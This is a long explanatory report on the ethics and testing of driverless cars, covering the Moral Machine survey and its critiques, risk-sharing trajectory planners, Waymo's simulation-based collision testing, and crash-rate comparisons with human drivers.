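Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then joined a larger team to put such dilemmas to people around the world. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website, opened in June 2016, where visitors saw two outcomes of an unavoidable crash and clicked on the one they preferred. In one example, the brakes fail, and the car can either kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. The site collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* puts the number of volunteers at 2.3 million.

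The team needed so many answers because each dilemma varied several things at once. The nine factors included the number of people, their age and sex, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. About 26 million dilemmas were possible. For each factor, the team calculated how much it changed a group's chance of being spared, averaged over all the other factors. The chance was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones, which means that respondents spared the young in roughly three choices out of four.

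Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured women, athletic characters and those of high social status, but less strongly.

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three groups by their residents' answers. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" group that included Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in a "Southern" group of mostly Latin American countries. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A manufacturer that wanted to follow local opinion would therefore have to program its cars differently in different places.

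The respondents chose to take part, however, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what society wants. Forty million answers make random error tiny, but they don't correct for differences between the public and people who play an online game about driverless cars. The scenarios also treated everyone's age and exactly who would die as certain. A real planner has only probabilities, and braking will often be a better response than choosing whom to hit.

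### When people may choose equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to pick one of two outcomes in each dilemma and could not say that a car should ignore age or sex. In 2017, a German ethics commission recommended ignoring both, in what Awad and colleagues call the first official guidelines on the subject. Rule 9 of the guidelines prohibits any distinction between victims by personal features such as age, but leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life in a dilemma.

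Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the apparent conflict between this rule and public opinion came from the forced choice. They surveyed 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons, in samples that roughly matched the national populations. Half the participants had to choose which group the car should kill, and their answers resembled the Moral Machine's. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most did. Between men and women, 87.7% of those forced to choose would save the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

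| Choice | German rules | Moral Machine | Bigman and Gray, with equal treatment on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many or few | Left open | Strongly favoured many | Equal treatment was not the most common answer |
| Young or old | No distinction | Strongly favoured the young | About 80% chose equal treatment |
| Women or men | No distinction | Favoured women | 97.9% chose equal treatment |
| High or low status | No distinction | Favoured high status | 84.7% would ignore status (second study) |

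In their published reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray's second study had used a more neutral version of the third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With this wording, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. A small majority, 53.1%, now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

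Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users who went on to an optional page after the dilemmas. The page had a slider for each factor, which users could set to the middle to show no preference. These users still favoured the young and the law-abiding, but their most common setting for sex, fitness and social status was equal treatment. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards the original results.

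Both teams' evidence suggests that people do not want cars to discriminate by sex, fitness or status, in line with the German rule. The teams still disagree about age. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child under a rule that ignores age, though they do not say that regulators should let cars favour children.

### Sharing small risks

Dilemmas this stark are rare, but a car divides up risk every time it chooses its position in a lane. If it passes between a cyclist and a lorry, moving away from the cyclist brings it closer to the lorry. It may hit neither on a given trip, but over millions of trips its choice of position affects who gets hurt.

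In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how driverless cars should distribute risk. Their preferences were strikingly similar across cultures, unlike those in the Moral Machine experiment. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident.

In a German experiment from December 2021, 1,807 participants, matched to the population by age, sex and region, each saw a driverless car between two other vehicles and could slide it left or right. The middle position gave the lowest chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone in the vehicles involved. On average, participants moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer occupants, although this made a collision more likely.

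They did this to about the same extent when they imagined themselves inside the driverless car, even though leaving the middle raised their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 of the participants, 92% correctly identified the middle as the safest place for the car's passenger, so most people probably understood that they were accepting more risk. People who would not buy a car that might deliberately kill them may still accept a slightly higher risk for the sake of others. But the risk here was imaginary, and they might choose differently in a real car.

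The participants gave a cyclist only marginally more room than a car with one occupant, but in the experiment a collision was as deadly for people in cars as for the cyclist. Real cyclists are much easier to injure, which is the main reason to give them more room, so the result doesn't show how closely the participants would pass a cyclist on the road.

### A planner that divides risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), of the Technical University of Munich, built a planner that takes this difference into account. Nature Machine Intelligence published their paper, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, in 2023. The planner generates candidate trajectories and calculates the risk each one creates for every road user, defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where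 other road users will go and how uncertain that prediction is.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the chance of a serious injury, which the team estimated from American crash records. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of road users A and B, and α is the angle between their directions. If a 2,000-kilogram car travelling at 14 metres per second hits a cyclist riding in the same direction at 4 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.6 metres per second and the car's by about 0.4. The harm formula also treats people inside a vehicle separately from people who are not. It ignores age and sex, as the German rule requires.

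Next, the planner sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist exceeds it and staying behind does not, the car has to stay behind, however much time it loses. The planner considers a riskier trajectory only if no better level is available, and then ignores comfort and progress until a valid trajectory appears.

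Among valid trajectories, the planner picks the one with the lowest weighted sum of risk, comfort and progress. The risk part combines four principles:

- Lowest total risk: the average risk of all road users should be low.
- Equality: the differences between their risks should be small.
- Protection of the worst-off: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer should be small, however unlikely it is.
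- Responsibility: the risk to people who created the danger counts for less, though it never drops out entirely.

An invented example shows how these principles can conflict. Suppose hitting the cyclist would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.8, while hitting the lorry instead would cause the car's passenger a harm of 0.2. The example ignores all other injuries, and the risks are per million passes.

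| Position of the car | Hits cyclist | Hits lorry | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 20 cm towards the lorry | 4 | 9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 40 cm towards the lorry | 3 | 14 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The middle position has the fewest collisions, moving 20 centimetres gives the lowest average risk, and moving 40 centimetres gives the most equal risks. With equal weights on average risk and equality, the totals are 6.6, 3.9 and 3.0, so the car moves 40 centimetres. Protecting the worst-off makes no difference because the greatest possible harm is 0.8 in all three positions, though slowing down would reduce it.

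That principle also has a problem of scale. A possible harm of 0.8 is far larger than an average risk of 2.5 in a million, so Geisslinger and colleagues shrink the harm by raising it to a power, γ. To bring the two numbers to a similar size, γ would have to be about 58, and a harm of 0.4 would then count for practically nothing. The choice of γ therefore largely determines which injuries this principle can prevent.

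The equality principle can even favour making someone less safe. In the second row, suppose the passenger's risk rose from 1.8 to 3.2 and the cyclist's stayed at 3.2. The average would rise from 2.5 to 3.2, but the difference would fall from 1.4 to zero, so the total would fall from 3.9 to 3.2. A lower total counts as better, yet the passenger would be worse off and nobody would benefit. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer can avoid it here by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk, but Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests.

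Responsibility is the hardest of the four to calculate. The planner works out where each road user could legally and physically go, and assigns responsibility to anyone who would collide outside that area. Drivers of heavy vehicles carry a little responsibility however they behave, because of the danger their vehicles pose. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that such a calculation can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

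### The planner in simulation

The team ran its planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. It compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. In its results, the team focused on the 100 highest risks to each group, because most of the others were close to zero.

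The ethical planner put pedestrians and cyclists at much lower risk than the selfish one did, while the risk to the car was similar. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the car that benefits those road users more than it harms the car. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car, because a collision would hurt them more.

These figures come from the same risk model that the planner was built to satisfy, so the injuries in the simulated crashes are a more independent test. The advantage was less clear there, as the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to road users outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and inaccuracies in the risk model, and still consider the results essentially confirmed, which seems generous. The experiment shows that the planner can redistribute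 calculated risk, but gives only weak evidence that it would reduce injuries.

The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the test. In February 2023, the university reported that it had validated the software only in simulation and planned to try it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that ethics is hard to define objectively, and so hard to measure and control. Balancing it against other aims mostly falls to the car's designer. The paper proposes a planner that can switch between different road users' perspectives when it minimises risk. This would make it easier to see whom a trajectory favours, but someone would still have to choose the perspective.

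### Judging whole trajectories

Most people can look at two ways of driving through a scene and say which they prefer, even though few could say what weight equality should have. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected these preferences for 92 traffic scenarios, each with several possible trajectories. Several people judged the trajectories in pairs, and the team used their answers to compare a rulebook with models learned from data.

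This is almost certainly the dataset on which Chang and colleagues later tested their ranked rules. It is better survey evidence than the Moral Machine in two ways: the scenes are closer to ordinary driving, and people judge the car's complete movement instead of a list of victims. But respondents do not have to give a reason. Someone who prefers the trajectory with more room for a cyclist may care about the cyclist's safety, the law or the passenger's nerves, and each reason would call for a different choice in another scene. Respondents also don't experience any delay the trajectory would cause.

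### How safe is safe enough?

Geisslinger and colleagues leave it to society to set the maximum acceptable risk. They suggest the safety of today's human drivers as a starting point, but expect people to demand that a machine be much safer.

*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews research that helps explain why. In a 2019 study by Nees, most people rated themselves as better drivers than average, so a promise that a car is safer than the average driver does not impress them. A woman who believes she has half the average crash risk would see a car with 40% fewer crashes than average as 20% more dangerous than driving herself. The review also cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues, in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did. The level of risk people accept may therefore depend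 on whether they answer a survey as drivers or as people whom drivers might hit.

The review criticises researchers for mostly asking how dangerous people find driverless cars, and much less often asking how dangerous they find human drivers. Without the second answer, it is hard to tell whether someone who rejects a driverless car wants less risk than she faces now or has not compared the two risks.

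### What surveys can settle

A regulator can use surveys to find out which rules the public would accept. A ban on choosing victims by sex or social status would probably have wide support, while a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers would meet resistance, at least if attitudes have not changed since 2015. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024) defends this use of public opinion in regulation and rejects some criticisms of the Moral Machine.

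Public support for a rule doesn't make it right. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody should program a car to copy it. Deciding which preferences should count takes a moral argument, because another survey would only add more preferences.

Surveys also cannot show how a particular car will behave. A company could adopt the most popular rule and still build a car that fails to detect a cyclist or misjudges a lorry's speed. The car's planner would then apply the rule to wrong estimates of the risks.

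## Simulation and track tests before release

Before a driverless car carries passengers, its developer needs to know how the finished system behaves in dangerous situations. Ordinary driving reveals this slowly, which *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes to the rarity of dangerous events and the huge number of details that define each one. According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a system matches human drivers' fatality rate. Developers therefore create dangerous situations themselves, mostly in simulation.

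### Where the test scenes come from

The simplest source of test scenarios is a recorded drive. Engineers feed the stored sensor data to new software and see what it would have done. Once the new software brakes or steers differently from the car that made the recording, the rest of the recording no longer matches the situation, because the cameras would have been in a different place and other drivers might have reacted. From then on, a simulator has to calculate what the car would have seen.

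Engineers can also reconstruct a real crash, invent a scene, or stage one on a closed track with mannequins in place of pedestrians. Later, the car drives on public roads with a trained test driver who can take over. After a takeover, nobody knows whether the car would have crashed on its own, so Waymo simulates what would have happened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports 47 contacts over about 6.1 million miles in 2019, of which 18 happened and 29 were simulated.

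### One test from start to verdict

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests Waymo ran before it opened driverless services in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts and that require an urgent reaction. In one, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery lorry into the car's path.

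Test engineers first specify the scene, including the speeds, the timing and anything that blocks the car's view. They usually stage it on a closed track and record it with the car's own sensors. They can then shift the other road users in the recording to create a closer conflict than would have been safe to stage. If a scene is too dangerous for the track, or needs something the track lacks, such as a tram, they generate the sensor data instead of recording it. The software under test then drives through the scene in simulation. Each part of the software runs with a delay near the longest measured in real cars, so that a fast laboratory computer doesn't make its reactions unrealistically quick.

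Waymo compares the result with a model of a human driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The model's reaction times come from recorded human crashes and near-crashes, and are longer when a danger develops gradually. The model is simulated braking, swerving left and swerving right, and only the best outcome counts, an advantage no human has. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes.

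The timing of a scene determines how much it can reveal, as this example with invented numbers shows. The car is travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h), brakes at 8 m/s² and doesn't swerve, and the pedestrian stays in its path. The reference driver takes 1 second to react, and the ADS takes 0.6 seconds.

| Distance when the pedestrian appears | Reference driver | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Hits at 43 km/h | Hits at 36 km/h |
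| 15 m | Hits at 35 km/h | Hits at 16 km/h |
| 20 m | Hits at 14 km/h | Stops in time |
| 25 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The two drivers' collision counts differ only at 20 metres. Waymo therefore avoids filling its library with scenes in which the reference driver can easily avoid a collision or can't avoid one at all. To check that a group of scenes is informative, its engineers vary the reference driver's reaction time and see whether the failure rate changes. If it doesn't, they add more scenes.

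Waymo sorts the scenes into 35 groups by type of conflict, and also into two large groups, one for conflicts with vehicles and one for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, the ADS must cause no more collisions or "serious injury events" than NIEON. A crash counts as a serious injury event if the predicted chance of a serious injury is at least 5% for a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child pedestrian, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A good record with vehicles therefore can't make up for a bad one with pedestrians, although a success in one scene can make up for a failure in another scene in the same group.

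The evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix contained more than 13,000 scenes, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the criterion on both measures, but do not say by how much.

They also describe a group of pedestrian scenes in which a new version did worse than the previous one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked harder and earlier. This produced more simulated contacts, though still few enough to pass. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and did no further testing. That may have been the right decision, but people still had to weigh the number of contacts against the manner of driving after the test produced its result.

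### Fatal crashes in Chandler, replayed

An earlier study, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), tested Waymo's automated driving system in simulations of real crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran a small driverless taxi service. The team started with every fatal crash there from 2008 to 2017 and excluded those that Waymo's cars would not face, such as crashes outside the conditions they are designed to drive in, according to Waymo's *replaying real life* (2021). The simulations used 72 crashes, 20 of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist, according to Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021).

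9to5Google reported that in 52 simulations, the automated driving system replaced the driver who had started the conflict and avoided every crash. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% of the crashes. It failed to avoid a crash or reduce its severity only when another vehicle struck it from behind.

The perfect score in the first role is less impressive than it sounds. If the original driver ran a red light, the software could prevent the crash just by stopping. Police had also reported that many of the drivers were impaired. And because every scene came from a crash that humans had failed to avoid, the study could not detect crashes that the software might cause in situations a human would have handled safely.

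Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) then made a harder comparison in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They also ran NIEON through the 16 conflicts in which the ADS had needed to brake or swerve urgently. They excluded cases where the car was struck from behind.

| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo ADS | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
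| Serious-injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

The ADS left 7% of the original injury risk, less than half the 16% that NIEON left. But the ADS prevented only two more collisions than NIEON, the collisions all came from a single suburb, and Waymo's own staff built both the simulation and the reference driver. These results are encouraging but too few to establish how the ADS compares with an attentive human in general.

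NIEON also starts each conflict at the speed and position the ADS chose. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way to isolate the emergency reaction. Suppose the ADS passes a cyclist with half a metre to spare and the cyclist wobbles. NIEON starts from the same half metre, so both may hit the cyclist, in which case the ADS is rated no worse than the reference driver. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the planner made the right trade-off in leaving so little room.

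### Making danger common, then correcting for it

Waymo's test scenes aren't weighted by how often each occurs in real traffic, so the results can't be converted into a crash rate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that does produce a crash rate. The simulated traffic mostly behaves like recorded human traffic, but at selected moments a trained network makes one of the vehicles do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test.

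The network is hard to train because dangerous events are rare in simulated driving. The team therefore deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on all the data did not. For the final test environment, the team rewarded the network for making the estimate of the crash rate as precise as possible, rather than simply for causing crashes.

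The estimate then needs a correction, known as importance sampling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oncoming van swerves into the car's path in one of every 10,000 natural encounters, and that the car crashes in 4% of those cases. The true rate is 4 crashes per million encounters. In the test environment, the van swerves in half of all encounters, so 1,000 encounters produce 500 swerves and about 20 crashes. An uncorrected count would put the crash rate at 2%, which is 5,000 times too high. Each crash therefore gets a weight:

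weight = natural probability / test probability = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

Each of the 20 crashes counts as 0.0002 of a crash, which gives 0.004 crashes in 1,000 encounters, or 4 per million, the true rate. Natural traffic would produce 20 crashes in about 5 million encounters. If a crash depends on several unlikely moves, the program multiplies their ratios.

In Feng and colleagues' basic experiment, each test was 400 metres of driving on a two-lane motorway. A simulated driver crashed in about one test in 310 in the dangerous environment and one in 6.3 million in natural traffic, so the average crash in the dangerous environment had a weight of about 1/20,000. Reaching the same precision took 91,000 tests (about 36,000 kilometres) in the dangerous environment and 190 million tests (about 76 million kilometres) in natural traffic.

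Feng and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, meaning that its average is the same as in their simulated natural traffic. Its accuracy for real roads depends on how well that traffic matches real drivers. If real vans swerved once in 1,000 encounters instead of once in 10,000, the estimate in the example would be a tenth of what it should be. Weighting also cannot correct for events the traffic model leaves out, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

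The team also ran a real car on two closed tracks, using an open-source automated driving system called Autoware. A simulator supplied virtual traffic, and the car reacted as though that traffic were on the track. This tested the real steering and brakes without endangering anyone. But lidar beams can't bounce off virtual vehicles, so the tests provide little evidence of whether the car would have detected real ones.

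*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) builds on this idea by adding risk fields, which are meant to give a learning system frequent, readable feedback about danger instead of only a rare signal when it crashes.

### Generated worlds

Kusano and colleagues noted in 2022 that Waymo was generating a growing share of its test scenes instead of recording them. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a much more powerful generator, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. It produces lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users around or have the car drive a different route. The examples include an elephant, a tornado and a flooded street with floating furniture. The model can also convert an ordinary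 dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

Waymo says engineers can use simulation to check whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. For instance, they could replay a drive in which the car followed a cyclist and test whether the car had room to pass. The answer would depend partly on how the simulated driver of an oncoming van behaved.

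Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely the generated data match real sensor data. The company could compare generated lidar of ordinary streets with recordings kept out of training, but it has no such recording of an elephant, because its fleet has never encountered one. Such scenes seem most useful for finding possible failures, because engineers can investigate each failure and decide whether it is realistic. If the car handles the generated elephant well, that is weaker evidence, because a real one may be harder to detect.

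### How well simulation matches reality

A simulator can be easier than reality and hide real failures, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call "false confidence," or it can produce failures that wouldn't happen on the road, which they call "false alarms."

Before each new driverless launch, Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenes on a track with the same software. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most of the scenes, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at each moment, which generally makes the conflict harder to escape. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the simulator does not underestimate collisions compared with the track. They also ran the whole evaluation about ten times, and the group scores rarely changed by more than 1.5%. The results are therefore repeatable, but any systematic error in the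 simulator would recur in every run.

Comparing total collisions can also hide disagreements about individual scenes. These results for 70 scenes are invented:

| | No collision on the track | Collision on the track |
|---|---|---|
| No collision in simulation | 60 | 3 |
| Collision in simulation | 5 | 2 |

The simulation has seven collisions and the track has five, so the simulator meets Waymo's requirement on totals, but three of the five track collisions did not occur in the simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing complete tables of this kind and reporting separately on scenes close to the boundary between passing and failing, where small errors matter most. If the pedestrian in the earlier example appears at 17 metres, an ADS that reacts in 0.6 seconds stops 0.8 metres short, but one that reacts in 0.7 seconds hits the pedestrian.

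Waymo's repeat tests also use only soft targets such as mannequins, because the car has to be able to hit them safely. The tests therefore don't directly check the 52% of scenes that involve a conflict with another vehicle.

Some researchers outside the driverless taxi companies have checked how well such tests match real driving. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared real driving with three kinds of test. Pure software simulation understated how much real driving varies, because its vehicle moved too perfectly. Using a real vehicle in a simulated scene made the movement more realistic but did not fix the simulated sensing. Only mixed reality, which inserts virtual obstacles into real sensor data, reproduced the failures seen in real driving.

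Simulated human drivers can be unrealistic too. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a published model of human driving on 3,279 real motorway lane changes. The researchers trained the model on each lane change, then put it in the same situation. It crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest. The model was designed to help a car's planner predict human drivers, but any simulator that used it to control traffic would have the same fault.

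Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. They checked which studies measured what the sensors detect, how the ADS drives, how the vehicle moves and whether it crashes. Only 61 studies measured at least two of these, and three measured all four. Even those three did not necessarily show whether a sensor error changed the test result. There is plenty of research on making simulated images look real, but much less evidence on how often simulation leads to the wrong conclusion about whether a car is ready.

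### Passing the list and failing outside it

Waymo's engineers choose the scenes in its library by systematically combining types of road user and manoeuvre, then checking the list against crash databases, recordings of human driving and Waymo's own road data. When the company moved from Chandler to denser cities, it found that its cars encountered eight or nine times as many pedestrians, and in San Francisco they were 50 times as likely to meet a crowd of more than 20. The engineers responded by adding scenes in which someone suddenly steps out of a crowd.

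No set of test scenes can cover every situation. If a scene has ten details with ten possible values each, there are ten billion combinations, and 13,000 scenes cover about one in 770,000. Kusano and colleagues reply that most combinations don't matter. When a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, for example, it makes little difference whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. They estimate that testing every possible appearance of an object would require hundreds or thousands of times as many scenes, with no demonstrable benefit. Their argument is reasonable for the number of lanes but less certain for appearance, because a neural network may recognise one pedestrian and miss another, even if a person would see little difference between them. Waymo tests perception separately for this reason.

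To find gaps in its library of test scenes, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions. Each was based on a moment when a test driver had taken over and another road user had started the conflict. The library did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of those, a vehicle was leaving a parking space or driveway in a way that nobody had anticipated. Waymo added scenes for the missing conflicts, but this method can only find the kinds of conflict that test drivers happen to meet.

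The collision-avoidance programme doesn't include sensor failures, which Waymo tests by other methods. Nor does it estimate what happens if the car stops hard or swerves to avoid a pedestrian and is then hit by a vehicle that wasn't part of the original conflict. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, criticise scenario tests in general for concentrating on collisions and neglecting other aspects of good driving. A car that waited indefinitely behind a parked lorry would pass a test that only counted collisions. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) also warns that if the reference driver is too careful, cars that imitate it could be too timid to be useful.

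A fixed list lets engineers compare each version of the software with the last on the same scenes. Waymo gives this as a reason for not using methods that search for new failures each time. But its engineers can run the list while developing the software, so they may improve its performance on those scenes more than its driving in general. A second set of scenes that the developers never saw would help to detect this.

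Waymo's main answer is not to rely on the list alone. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents collision-avoidance testing as one of several programmes. In another, which the company calls simulated deployment, new software drives through a much larger volume of recorded traffic, including ordinary situations that nobody selected as dangerous. This can expose failures missing from the list, which engineers then add.

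## Crash rates on public roads

Once a driverless service is running, outsiders can compare its crashes per mile with the human benchmark, which is the same rate for people driving in the same places. The main difficulty is deciding which crashes and miles to include.

Waymo has published the longest record. According to its Safety Impact hub, a website with downloadable crash data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the car by the end of June 2026. The company puts its rate of crashes with serious injury or death 95% below the human benchmark, and its rate of crashes with any injury 82% below.

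### Which crashes count

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated cars under a Standing General Order. For its first four years, the order covered even trivial contact. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, gives the example of a car scraping its underside as it turns into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or more than roughly $1,000 in damage, and many do not report even those crashes.

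Comparing raw totals would therefore count scratches to a driverless car but not to a human-driven one. Waymo's hub focuses on three outcomes that appear in both kinds of record: an injury of any severity, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death. For the last of these, the company requests the police report and counts the crash if the police recorded anyone as incapacitated or killed. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone in the whole crash sequence. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was legally parked, because police data on human drivers leave them out too.

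A change in reporting rules can change the reported crash rate even if the driving stays the same. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) puts Waymo's reported crashes at about 57 per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Part of the fall is probably due to a 2025 amendment to the order, which raised the threshold for reporting minor damage. Waymo's injury crash rate shows no similar improvement. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, gives a rate of 0.41 per million miles up to October 2023. The rate for all miles up to June 2026 was 0.67, but the mix of cities had changed, so the increase doesn't show that the cars got worse.

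Another mistake is to compare a rate of crashes with a rate of crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. When a Waymo car and a human driver collide, Waymo's record gains one crashed vehicle, so the fair benchmark is the rate of crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate instead would make Waymo look almost twice as bad in comparison.

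### Matching the miles

Waymo builds its benchmark from state crash records and official mileage estimates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways, in the counties where Waymo's cars drive. Waymo then adjusts it for location within each county.

An invented example shows why the adjustment matters. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre and the rest in the suburbs, their overall rate is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with 4.8, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix. A fleet with a rate of 1.2 is 57% below 2.8 and 75% below 4.8. Real differences between places are just as large. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

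The adjustment does not account for time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo. If they do less, the comparison is unfair to human drivers.

The human benchmark also needs an estimate of crashes that were never reported to the police. Waymo uses NHTSA's figure of 32% for injury crashes, so it divides the reported human rate by 0.68, which raises it from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 82% lower than the corrected human rate and 74% lower than the uncorrected one. Waymo acknowledges that the national figure may be wrong for particular cities. It makes no correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, although some of those probably go unreported too.

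### Results by type of crash

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the main peer-reviewed study. It covers 56.7 million rider-only miles up to January 2025 and sorts crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and fewer involving only the car itself. No type of crash was significantly more common than in the human benchmark.

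The figures to June 2026 cover nearly five times the distance. In this table, "expected" means the number of injury crashes average human drivers would have had over the same miles.

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
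| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Set off by an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead by keeping its distance, but it has much less control over whether the vehicle behind hits it.

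*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used federal reports from all operators to examine which vehicle hit which. Among human drivers, a vehicle in a rear-end crash is as likely to strike as to be struck. In the more severe rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, the driverless car was struck about eight times as often as it did the striking.

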